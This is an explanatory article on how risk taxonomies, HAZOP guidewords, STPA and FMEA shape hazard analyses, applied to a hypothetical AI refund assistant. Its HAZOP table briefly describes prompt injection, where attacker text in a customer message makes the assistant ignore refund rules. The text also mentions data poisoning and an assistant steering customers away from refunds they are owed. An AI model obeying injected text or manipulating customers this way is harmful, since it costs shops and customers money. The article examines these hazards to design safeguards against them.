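# How risk taxonomies, guidewords and checklists shape what AI hazard analyses find

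## Hazard analysis and the lists that guide it

Hazard analysis is an organised attempt to list the ways a system could cause harm, before or during its use. Industries such as chemicals, aviation and offshore oil have long relied on it, and people who build, audit and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed many of their methods. *Hazard identification* (2022), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, describes it as usually a brainstorm among experienced people who know the facility. Those people tend to work from a list, such as a set of risk categories, some prompt words or a form with boxes to tick. The list helps them, but it also directs their attention, so it has some influence over what they find and what they miss.

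Missed hazards matter because engineers estimate likelihoods and design safeguards only for hazards that somebody has written down. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, also defines a safe product as one protected only against recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The public tends to assume that "safe" means protected against all hazards.

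### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage that a system has done to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. The ISO/IEC guide defines these terms similarly, but limits harm to damage to health, property or the environment. AI writers often want a wider definition of harm. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) also count negative social developments as harms.

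An imaginary customer-service assistant, built on a large language model, reads messages from a shop's customers, consults their account records and can issue refunds. One hazard is that the assistant will act on a refund request from somebody who does not own the account. The harm is the money that the shop or the customer would lose as a result. To state the risk, an analyst has to say how often this is likely to happen and how much money would be lost each time. The ISO/IEC guide divides the likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the assistant, these would be the number of strangers who request refunds, the share of those requests it grants, and whether anyone can stop the payment.

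*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives a similar example for language models in general. The hazard is that a model generates biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. The risk is that hazard together with its severity ("critical") and likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

Hazards are also easy to confuse with their causes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state whichever way the wind blows. "Brake failure", by contrast, is a possible cause of a hazard. The distinction is important in the handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because STPA looks for unsafe interactions between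 parts of a system as well as for broken parts.

Terminology varies between documents. Gipiškis and colleagues write "risk source" where most engineers write "hazard". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential danger. According to a summary of the OECD terms by techUK, a British technology trade body, a serious AI hazard can be either an event or a standing circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. That would include near misses, which an engineer might record separately.

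### Taxonomies, guidewords and checklists

A taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting risks or harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine types of harm, including physical, psychological, reputational and environmental harm, and divides them into 69 specific harms. A refund sent to a stranger would go under "financial and business". Sorting harms this way lets people count them, compare them and pass them to whoever deals with them.

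Analysts generate hazards with guidewords, which are short words such as "no", "more" or "late" that they apply to part of a design to suggest a deviation from what the designers intended. The best-known set belongs to the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for which IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international standard. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, works through the transfer of fuel from a tanker to another ship. Applying "no" to "flow" gives "no flow". The team then asks what could stop the fuel, thinks of a closed valve at the pump inlet, and traces the consequences: a pump that runs dry, possible damage, a leak into the sea, and perhaps a fire.

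A checklist is a fixed list of items or tests to go through before a decision, and its proper use is verification. Before the shop turns on its assistant, a manager might confirm that refunds have an upper limit, that staff can reverse a payment, and that testers have tried to extract other customers' data. NOPSEMA advises using checklists only as a final check on other studies, never as the sole tool, because they may not cover hazards peculiar to one facility and do not encourage lateral thinking.

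The same list often does more than one of these jobs. Gipiškis and colleagues group their catalogue of AI risk sources into categories but designed it for use as a checklist. Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy of the conditions in which an AI system will operate (its users, its data, its field of application and so on) and asks analysts to consider every category, even those that do not look risky, so the taxonomy also serves as a set of prompts. This responds to Khlaaf's criticism that earlier work collects all the harms that models might cause but does not show anyone how to find those harms in a particular system. For example, a shop with a long catalogue of AI harms still has to work out which of them its refund assistant could produce, and how.

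### Five ways a list can steer an analyst

Most obviously, lists affect which hazards analysts think of. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that HAZOP teams often pick the quantities to examine (flow, pressure and the like) from a checklist instead of working out what each part of the plant is for, and that they probably miss scenarios as a result. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but accident histories make it believable. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. No component had failed, so a list of component failures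 would not have led an analyst to consider this accident. Leveson and Thomas argue more generally that naming component causes too early makes less obvious causes easy to overlook.

A list can also look complete when it is not, which can make analysts overconfident even if they have found everything the list could help them find. According to ASEMS Online, the HAZOP guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems", but the same page lists disadvantages of the method, including a focus on single failures and a need for modification outside process hazards. NOPSEMA adds that HAZOP goes through a plant section by section and so may miss hazards that arise between sections. It also describes how a team can be thorough about equipment, which is easy to list, but much less thorough about activities and operating states, which are harder to list. The resulting document can still be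 long and orderly enough to look complete.

Lists can also affect estimates of likelihood, because people's probability judgments tend to change with how the possibilities are divided. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Suppose a form for the refund assistant has four headings for wrongful refunds: fraud by customers, fraud by outsiders, fraud by staff, and technical error. An analyst who has little to go on and spreads the probability evenly will put fraud at 75 per cent. If the form had a single heading for fraud, the same analyst would put it at 50 per cent, though the assistant would be no different. The "other" category at the end of many lists raises the same problem, because it has to hold every possibility without its own heading. Psychologists have tested this with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes.

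After a hazard is found, the list determines how it is classified. A refund to a stranger might be a security problem, a privacy problem or a financial loss, and in many companies each of those has a different owner. The taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues separates "personal health deterioration", a physical harm, from "damage to public health", a societal one, though they accept that the first may become the second when enough people fall ill. They also measured how far people agree on such classifications. Over nine rounds, their working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 recorded incidents, and they scored the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which reaches 1 when annotators agree perfectly. They do not expect it ever to reach 1. Such disagreement need not hide a harm, since annotators could list any number of harms per incident, but it does affect any count by category.

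Lastly, a list gives the analyst a stopping point. A team may stop when it reaches the last row, even if it knows the form leaves things out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an exercise that removes this stopping point. People who make decisions about AI safety have to find two or three substantive errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing beforehand how many there are. Finding one error therefore gives them no reason to stop reading.

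Only some of these effects are anchoring, which is the pull of a value or example seen first on a later judgement. If the shop's form suggests "one in a thousand" as a typical rate of wrongful refunds, and the analyst's own estimate ends up close to that figure, the analyst has anchored. A worked example at the top of the form could have the same effect, if every hazard the analyst then writes down is a variation on it. Changing the suggested figure and the headings one at a time separates anchoring, where the estimate moves with the figure, from partition dependence, where it moves with the headings. A hazard that never occurred to anyone because it had no heading is an example of neither, since nobody made an estimate.

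### How to show that a list has a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of hazard that analysts regularly miss when they use a given frame, meaning the set of categories or questions through which they examine the system. They cannot detect a blind spot from inside the frame, because the missing hazard leaves no visible gap, such as an empty row. NOPSEMA warns operators who reuse old studies about this problem. If an earlier study found no hazard, there may have been none, but the study may also have been inadequate, its authors may have screened the hazard out on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since. Detecting a blind spot therefore requires a standard from outside the frame, and researchers have four to choose from.

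Studies that compare taxonomies judge one list against another. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from AI agents in the workplace with ten established classifications, and reports that only the two classifications made specifically for agents fully represent manipulative behaviour by agents. Abercrombie and colleagues compare their nine harm types with eight other taxonomies. Of the nine taxonomies, including their own, eight cover psychological harm and only four cover environmental harm. Larger collections, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, can also be used for comparison. This method takes little work, but it tends to favour the taxonomy that supplies the categories. For example, the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues covers all nine categories in their table because the categories are its own. The method also cannot expose a gap that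 all the lists share, and a difference between two lists does not prove that analysts who use the shorter one will miss anything.

Some studies check risk lists against recorded AI incidents. Their concern, Kong (2026) reports in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, is that taxonomies derived from regulation or theory may miss the failures of deployed systems. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) indicates the size of the gap, though for remedies rather than hazards. An existing taxonomy sorted 831 measures for reducing AI risk, all from published frameworks, into four categories and 23 subcategories. Responses to real incidents added four more categories and nine subcategories. Incidents are evidence of real failures, but they are a poor guide to what has not happened yet. NOPSEMA treats each one as a single example from a vast range of possible incidents, useful as a quality check on a more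 systematic search. Companies also have little incentive to report their own AI failures, as Abercrombie and colleagues point out.

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter can plant faults in advance, as in the error-finding exercise for safety decision-makers. Because the experimenter knows how many faults there are, they can calculate the share each participant found, which is impossible with an incident database. However, the faults are only as varied as the person planting them can imagine, and that person may well have used a list.

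The remaining standard is a second team, which analyses the same system with a different list or method, or with none. Researchers use this standard to compare methods of hazard analysis, and the second "team" can be a language model. Leveson and Thomas say that in many such comparisons STPA found every scenario the traditional methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing had failed. They add that in some cases an accident had occurred that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. If that holds up, it is unusually good evidence, since it combines a second team's analysis with a recorded incident. But the claim comes from people who developed and teach the method, and for some of the comparisons they cite presentations at STPA workshops. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, because someone still has to judge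 whether the extra scenarios could really happen. Two teams with the same training may also overlook the same things.

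## HAZOP guidewords and their use on AI systems

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online, ICI had reviewed how different parts of the company examined plant designs and wanted a more formal method, because the quality of the existing techniques depended too heavily on who was in the study team. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, date the groundwork to 1963 and trace it to an earlier technique called "critical examination". The engineers designed HAZOP to study a large, continuously running plant in its steady state, a choice that still affects what HAZOP teams find.

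H. G. Lawley published the classic account of HAZOP in the journal *Chemical Engineering Progress* in 1974. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, published a guide in 1977, and the IEC issued an international standard in 2001 and revised it in 2016. Primatech calls HAZOP the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. Pasman and Rogers describe it as a cornerstone of the analyses that American safety rules require of chemical plants, in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*.

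### How a study works

A HAZOP team usually has three to eight members, including a leader who knows the method. They start from a drawing of the design and divide it into nodes, which in a chemical plant are mostly vessels and the pipes between them. For each node they write down the design intent, meaning what the designers want that part to do, and list the attributes that describe it, such as flow, temperature and pressure. (Process engineers say "parameters" and the 2016 standard says "properties", but Primatech treats the terms as equivalent.)

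The team then takes one attribute and applies each guideword to it in turn. Where a combination makes sense, as "no flow" did for the transfer of fuel between ships, they look for causes and consequences and note the safeguards already in the design. If these look too weak, they recommend another. Someone records the results as a row in a table. Primatech estimates that a simple node takes about two hours and a complex one four to six hours or more.

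The standard set has seven guidewords. Suppose that a pump should move 100 litres of acid into a tank:

- "No" means that no part of the intention happens, and nothing happens in its place. The pump moves no acid.
- "More" is an increase in quantity. The pump moves 120 litres.
- "Less" is a decrease in quantity. The pump moves 80 litres.
- "As well as" means that the whole intention happens together with something else. Water enters the tank along with the acid.
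- "Part of" means that only some of the intention happens. The acid arrives without an additive that it should contain.
- "Reverse" is the logical opposite of the intention. Acid flows out of the tank and back through the pump.
- "Other than" means that no part of the intention happens and something quite different does. The pump moves another chemical.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives a longer list of guidewords, adapted from the 2001 standard, that adds "early", "late", "before" and "after".

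Combining guidewords with attributes takes some interpretation. Primatech points out that "no temperature" means nothing, and that "as well as flow" is not meaningful as it stands. Analysts have to ask what else could happen while the material is flowing, such as a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe.

### The refund assistant in a HAZOP table

The shop's refund assistant can go through the same procedure. Take two nodes, the point where the assistant checks a request and the point where it pays. The checking node has three attributes: the customer's message, the customer's identity and the account record. The payment node also has three: the recipient, the amount and the confirmation that the assistant sends. With seven guidewords, that makes 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 combinations. Five of the rows might look like this:

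| Node and attribute | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking: identity | No | The assistant acts without evidence of who is writing | It accepts an order number as proof | A stranger gets the refund | The payment software requires a login |
| Checking: message | As well as | The message contains a request and also text that looks like instructions from the shop | An attacker wrote the extra text | The assistant ignores the refund rules | The payment software enforces the rules itself |
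| Checking: account record | Other than | The assistant opens another customer's record | Two customers share a name | The assistant refunds the wrong order and reveals private data | The software finds records by login only |
| Payment: amount | More | The assistant refunds more than the price of the item | It reads the total for the whole order | The shop loses money | The software caps refunds at the item's price |
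| Payment: recipient | Reverse | The shop takes money from the customer | The assistant calls the function for charges | The customer loses money | The assistant has no access to charges |

The row about extra instructions describes what security researchers call prompt injection. A team that had never heard of it could still find it by applying "as well as", a guideword decades older than the attack. This is an advantage over a checklist of known attacks, which would not have helped the team find prompt injection until somebody added it.

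Other combinations look meaningless, such as "more identity", but this one applies to joint accounts, where two people can claim the same refund. The team will record that hazard only if someone present thinks of joint accounts, and ICI wanted HAZOP to remove this dependence on who attends. The seven guidewords also don't cover time, so without "early" or "before", a team could easily miss a refund that goes out before the customer has returned the goods.

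### Harms without a deviation

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) states HAZOP's assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. This is mostly reasonable for a chemical plant, since nobody intends the plant to leak, but an AI system's design intent may itself be the problem. Suppose the shop instructs its assistant to offer vouchers and to mention cash refunds only if a customer insists. The assistant does this politely and reliably, and thousands of customers give up money that the shop owes them. A team could work through all 42 combinations without recording this harm, because the assistant is doing what its designers wanted.

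Chemical engineers have a similar problem. Lihou (1990), writing about the lessons of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, observes that studies following the sequence in the 1977 guide "slavishly" often omit conceptual questions, such as why a design is the best way to achieve its aim. If the team does find a fault in the concept, it may by then be too late to fix it cheaply. Lihou therefore wants a separate study of the concept before anyone draws the detailed diagrams.

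HAZOP also has trouble with misuse of a function that works correctly. Suppose a thief logs in with a stolen password, asks for a refund on a real order and diverts the money to a new card. The login is valid, the message contains no hidden instructions and the amount is right. The team can still catch this if it has written the intent as "the owner of the account receives the refund", because "other than" applied to the recipient then covers the thief. If it has written "the logged-in customer receives the refund", there is no deviation, because the thief is the logged-in customer. Primatech says that no universal standard exists for what to include in a design intent, so the choice is up to the team, which makes it before applying any guidewords.

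Slow social effects are even harder to find. Over two years, the staff who used to judge refunds may get so out of practice that nobody can notice when the assistant starts to make poor decisions. No single refund shows a deviation. Primatech recommends "global nodes", which represent the whole process, for matters such as floods, power cuts and human factors. The shop's team could add one for the refund service, give it the attribute "staff skill", and apply the guideword "less". This produces the right deviation, but whoever chose "staff skill" as an attribute had already thought of the hazard, so the guideword added very little.

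In HAZOP, guidewords supply the form of a deviation and attributes supply its subject. Guiochet says that the choice of attributes is very important because the whole study relies on it, and that no systematic method exists for adapting the guidewords to a new field. Analysts usually rely on experience instead. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) points out that people who rely on past observations and accident records may struggle to identify hazards they have not met before. A shop with a new AI assistant has almost no such records, whereas a refinery team can draw on decades of them.

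### The same assistant under STPA and FMEA

STPA uses a different vocabulary. As Leveson and Thomas teach it, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the shop, managers set the refund rules, staff supervise the assistant and can pause it, and the assistant controls payments. For each control action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

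- The controller does not provide the action, and a hazard follows.
- The controller provides the action, and a hazard follows.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Applying these types to "issue a refund" suggests that the assistant might withhold money the shop owes, pay an account thief, or pay before the goods come back. Duration hardly matters for a single payment, but it does matter when staff pause the assistant, because they might halt refunds during a wave of fraud and lift the pause before the fraud is over.

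The most useful difference is the type "provides the action", which does not presuppose a departure from the design. Analysts look for circumstances in which an action is dangerous even though the controller carries it out correctly, so they can find the thief without rewriting the design intent. They can also find the voucher policy if they treat the managers' instruction as a control action and have listed customers' money among the losses. They can still find the decline in staff skill only if somebody names it, or something it leads to, at the start.

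In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by listing a system's components, then write down how each can fail and trace the effects. Pasman and Rogers describe it as a complement to HAZOP that deals with equipment reliability. In the shop, the components would include the language model, the account database and the payment service. If the payment service completes a refund but fails to confirm it, the assistant may try again and refund the customer twice. Analysts using FMEA would find this scenario quickly because a missing reply is a familiar failure in such services. The language model is harder to analyse this way because the ways it can fail don't fit into a short list. "Gives a wrong answer" is a failure mode of sorts, but it covers errors as different as misreading a digit and obeying a fraudster.

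| Hazard | HAZOP (seven guidewords) | STPA | FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays the same refund twice | "More" on amount | "Provides", when the customer already has the money | The payment service fails to confirm |
| The assistant pays before the goods come back | No direct cue without "early" or "before" | "Too early" | No cue |
| A thief with a stolen password gets the refund | "Other than" on recipient, if the intent names the account's owner | "Provides", when the person logged in is a thief | No cue |
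| Staff lift a pause while fraud continues | No cue, since staff are outside both nodes | "Stops too soon" | No cue |
| Staff get out of practice at judging refunds | No cue without a global node | Only if analysts name a related loss | No cue |

Because anyone who fills in such a table already knows the hazards, the table shows which hazards each vocabulary has words for, but not how many a real team would find. HAZOP would also cover more of these hazards with a third node for supervision by staff.

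Comparisons on real systems also favour STPA, with some reservations. Teikari, who reviewed HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA for nuclear plant control systems, reports that in some systems STPA found faults that the traditional methods had missed. In 2025, researchers applied STPA to a frontier AI deployment and found causal factors that were absent from an earlier safety argument. Qi and colleagues, however, prefer to start from HAZOP because it is relatively easy to conduct and its results are clearer to communicate. Guiochet objects that STPA does not model use scenarios and represents users as "controllers", which is unclear when a person and a robot are in physical contact.

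### Guidewords for robots and learning systems

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, replaces the plant drawing with diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software, and takes the attributes from those diagrams. A "use case", for example, describes one task and has conditions that must hold before, during and after it. One of Guiochet's robots is a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients to stand up. One condition for the standing-up task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to that condition produces a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, so the patient may fall. The task has nine conditions and the method applies six guidewords to each, which makes 54 possible deviations.

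Because the diagrams already contain much of what the robotics experts and doctors know, a single analyst can do most of the work and ask the experts to check it. Guiochet reports on three robot projects, each with a different analyst, who needed less than half a month of working time. The analysts considered between 993 and 2,520 deviations per project, using the use cases and the sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between a person and a robot. They ended up with between 16 and 28 hazards.

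Judging by the same figures, the analysts appear to have used the method in very different ways, even though they worked from a fixed set of guidewords and had trained in the same laboratory. Guiochet describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity. Yet one analyst interpreted 42 per cent of the deviations from the sequence diagrams (589 of 1,397), another 24 per cent and the third only 4 per cent (87 of 2,196). The analyst with the lowest share also had the longest list of hazards, so a low share does not necessarily mean careless work.

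For the walking frame, Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. HAZOP-UML found every hazard the workshop had found and several more. One of the new hazards, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up only once in the entire analysis, which is a good argument for going through every combination. However, the method's inventor ran the comparison, the workshop was a preliminary exercise, and nobody checked either list against later accidents. Guiochet does not claim completeness, and says that the method leaves out "machine" hazards such as electrocution and does not explicitly represent environmental conditions such as poor light.

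Engineers can draw the task of robots like these. But when a system learns from data, part of its behaviour comes from training, which a drawing of the finished product does not show. Qi and colleagues therefore apply HAZOP at three levels. The system level covers sensors, software and data links, much as in an ordinary study. The "ML-lifecycle" level covers the development of the machine-learning model, from data collection and labelling to deployment. The "inner-ML" level covers the layers of the neural network. Their example is an underwater robot that must recognise a dock and steer into it.

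At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic course, perhaps because a camera has stopped sending data. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to poor accuracy, because people mislabelled training images. At the inner level, "wrong extracting" leads to lost image information, because somebody chose unsuitable settings for a layer. Qi and colleagues call the problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because they cannot cause an accident until they affect the hardware.

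To make this work, they redefine some of the old guidewords, so that "more" and "less" refer to amounts of data, and add five new ones: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Wrong" can go with any attribute and gives the analyst little to think about. "Perturbed" is much more specific. It refers to interference by an outside attacker, and they use it to record known attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the training data. It will probably remind analysts of such attacks, as a checklist would, but it is less likely than the old guideword "as well as" to lead them to an attack that nobody has seen before.

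The three levels extend the analysis towards the model's internals, but not to the people the system affects or the institutions that rely on it, so the analysis would still miss the voucher policy and the decline in staff skill. A shop that rents its language model from another company cannot examine the inner level. The method also allows analysts to skip that level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the levels above, but it is hard to see how they could know that they had.

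Qi and colleagues illustrate their method on the underwater robot but do not count the hazards it finds beyond those of an ordinary HAZOP or STPA. They concede that the choice of guidewords is quite subjective, and that shared guidewords link the levels only when experts happen to pick the same words. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines HAZOP with fault trees to set numerical safety targets for the machine-learning parts of underwater robots. A hazard that the HAZOP misses has no branch in the fault tree, so it may end up with no target.

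### How much HAZOP studies find

Better evidence on completeness comes from chemical plants. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports a test of several analysis methods on a new plant in Denmark that separated methanol from another product. The team, which included the plant's design engineer, its safety officer and analysts from the Risø National Laboratory, applied the methods one after another as the company designed, built and started up the plant.

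HAZOP came first and found 35 per cent of the roughly 200 significant hazards that were visible in the diagrams. The team then carried out an "action error analysis", going through the operating instructions and considering what would happen if the operator made a mistake at each step. That raised the total to 99 per cent. A search based on some 2,000 past accidents brought it to 99.5 per cent, and checks by the safety officer found the rest. When the plant started up, about twenty more hazards appeared that nobody could have found in the diagrams, so the team estimated that the desk work had found about 90 per cent of all the hazards.

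The 35 per cent figure assumes that the team had eventually found every hazard, which nobody could know so soon after start-up, and the report is labelled interim. The figure also describes a particular form of HAZOP, in which the team worked from a printed list of physical disturbances such as high pressure or reverse flow. Because HAZOP came first, the study does not show how much action error analysis would have found alone.

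The reason for the gap is clearer than its exact size. The HAZOP missed many hazards in which an operator opened a valve by mistake or forgot to close one. The operating instructions did not exist yet, so the team could not tell which position of a valve was normal at a given moment. Most of the words used in action error analysis, which include "too early", "too late", "omitted", "too much" and "wrong object", closely resemble HAZOP guidewords. The large gain therefore came mainly from applying familiar words to something new, the operator's actions, with better information about those actions.

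Taylor and colleagues also saw that a more detailed list could help. Their HAZOP tables for an earlier plant had blank spaces for causes, but for the distillation unit they printed the most common causes on the form. On comparable equipment, they recorded 9 disturbances without the list and 19 with it, and the resulting design changes rose from 2 to 12. They thought the list stimulated the imagination, especially late in a long session when people were tired. The plants differed and the team had learned from the first analysis, so the list may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that lists only narrow people's thinking.

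The same study has an example of the opposite effect. After start-up, product froze in the condenser and blocked it more often than the team had expected. The team had considered blockages, but the authors suspect that work on another cause, an unheated pipe, drew attention away from the condenser. They call the hazard "masked" and add that their checklist for vessels tends to hide problems with heat exchangers.

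Shortly before start-up, the team discovered that a single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. They had found this problem during the design, but the action sheet was ambiguous and a partial fix had made the problem look solved, so this serious oversight had little to do with lists or guidewords.

A complete analysis is also of little use if most of its findings are false alarms. Taylor and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the hazards they identified still looked significant once the plant was complete. Software that fills in HAZOP tables has sometimes done much worse. Pasman and Rogers write that the developers of HAZID, a program from around 2000, reported that only 10 to 30 per cent of its scenarios were correct and useful. Other developers claim much better results. Language models can now fill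 in these tables too.

HAZOP is less disciplined in ordinary practice than in the Risø experiment. For *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues sent a questionnaire to ten offshore oil and gas operators in the 1990s and interviewed seven of them. A large majority had altered the 1977 guide, each in its own way, and the researchers found it difficult to judge whether the changes were improvements. Some operators recorded only the deviations that called for action, so a later reader could not tell whether the team had considered the others.

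The companies also differed in how they handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be distinctly more hazardous than normal operation. Some studied them separately and others included them in the study of normal operation. Rushton and colleagues considered some of the procedures deficient in this respect. They chose the ten companies for variety, so the companies' answers do not show how common each practice was, and the survey did not count missed hazards. But it does suggest that HAZOP's failure in the Risø study to identify the hazards of changing from one state to another was not peculiar to one Danish plant.

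Some practitioners blame such gaps on the way companies use HAZOP. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, says that teams find nearly all major accident scenarios if they also study start-up, shutdown and maintenance step by step, and if they have a competent leader, expert members and up-to-date documents. It says that when a study misses something, the client had usually not agreed to the extra work. The Risø results support the advice about operating steps. The argument is less convincing as a defence of HAZOP, because the consultancy sells the studies and sets so many conditions that at least one was probably unmet before almost any accident.

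Studies that look back after an incident give a lower figure. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that they commonly find analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. This probably understates what HAZOP can do, because companies add safeguards against the scenarios they foresee, which leaves unforeseen ones overrepresented among the accidents that still happen. Even so, half is far from the near-complete coverage that practitioners sometimes promise.

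Paul Baybutt published the most systematic critique of HAZOP in 2015, in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises a dozen groups of weaknesses, including the limitations of the guidewords, the difficulty of identifying important deviations, the handling of several deviations that occur together, and a "deceptive sense of security" that comes from the apparent structure of a study. Pasman and Rogers describe the critique as based on Baybutt's experience, so it does not measure how often each weakness matters. They conclude that even after a laborious study, a team cannot be sure it has defined all the important scenarios, and that companies should keep learning from near misses.

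### Does "other than" cover everything?

Supporters of HAZOP dispute that its vocabulary leaves things out. Primatech maintains that a team can generate any conceivable deviation by applying one of the standard guidewords to the right attribute. This claim depends heavily on "other than", which stands for any complete substitute for what the designers intended. In the refund example, it covers payment to a thief, a member of staff or a company that no longer exists, as well as any new kind of wrong recipient that somebody thinks of later.

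The claim is nearly true logically, but it requires the team to have listed "the right attribute", which is a large condition. "Other than" covers every alternative to a listed attribute, but it doesn't cover attributes missing from the list. *Ontological Analysis* proposes a more formal way of using HAZOP, which relies on an explicit ontology, an account of what exists in the system, to expose completeness issues in the use of guidewords. This helps with objects that engineers can define, but it would be much harder to define in advance everything about a society that a refund assistant might change.

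Another objection is that a guideword broad enough to cover everything doesn't bring any particular deviation to mind. Rushton and colleagues say that some guidewords have "a catch-all quality which is hard to do justice to", and that how complete a study is depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret the words. They add that a team may consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise its cause or consequence.

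Guiochet's counts allow a rough test, because HAZOP-UML uses "other than" in both narrow and open-ended ways. Applied to a condition, it means that the robot takes a true condition to be false or a false one to be true. In an industrial robot project, the analyst interpreted all 95 of these deviations, and they made up more than half of the interpreted deviations from use cases. Applied to the contents of a message, it means that the type or number of values is not what the receiver expects, and the analyst interpreted 98 of 112. Applied to the order of messages, it means only that "unexpected message is sent", and the analyst interpreted 25 of 97, compared with 75 of 91 when "no" was applied to the same messages.

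These figures come from one analyst on one project, and the attributes differ in more than how precisely Guiochet defined the guideword. An interpreted deviation is also not necessarily a hazard. Still, the pattern fits the objection, since "other than" was very productive where Guiochet had specified the "other" and much less so where the analyst had to supply it.

The Risø study supports this. The printed forms for the distillation unit left a space for causes that were not on the list, a catch-all much like "other than". The team still missed that a valve could remain open from an earlier step of the process. The authors think that even if they had considered a leak from that vessel, they would have thought only of a valve that fails open. They added "valve remains open from previous step" to the checklist rather than asking future teams to think harder about the blank space.

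A shop could do the same for its assistant by listing "the person logged in is not the owner of the account" or "the assistant follows a rule that is unfair to customers" next to "other than" on its form. Each entry would make one hazard easier to find, but someone would have to know about the hazard before adding it.

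## What competing AI risk taxonomies have a place for

A team can borrow entries for its form from a published taxonomy of AI risks instead of inventing new ones. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them published after 2020. Their taxonomies are organized on different principles, so a hazard with an obvious heading in one may have none in another.

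### Six principles of division

Three well-known taxonomies sort harms. One of them, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), was written for researchers and developers and has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It labels ten of its 20 subcategories "observed" and the other ten "anticipated". Fraud was among the anticipated ones in 2022, so those labels need updating for use today.

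In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) also write for people who work on AI, but they start from social life and aim to help practitioners reduce harm. They derive five kinds of harm from a survey of 172 papers. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, and allocative harms include unfairly denying people money or opportunities. The other three kinds are worse service for some groups, harms between people, and harms to social systems such as the economy or politics.

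Abercrombie and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the general public, including journalists, campaigners and people with a complaint, because they argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments. It therefore covers what happened to somebody and leaves out the cause. A person who has lost a welfare payment can find "benefits/entitlements loss" without knowing whether the fault was in the training data or the software. The working group deliberately concentrated on near-term and documented harms, which suits complaints but leaves less room for hazards that have not hurt anyone yet. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when it was published.

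Slattery and colleagues wanted a common reference for developers, regulators, auditors and researchers. They found that frameworks were hard to combine because some explained how risks arise but had only broad categories, while others listed specific harms but left out their causes. They built two taxonomies and tried to place every risk in both. In the Causal Taxonomy, they record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, which they split into 24 subdomains.

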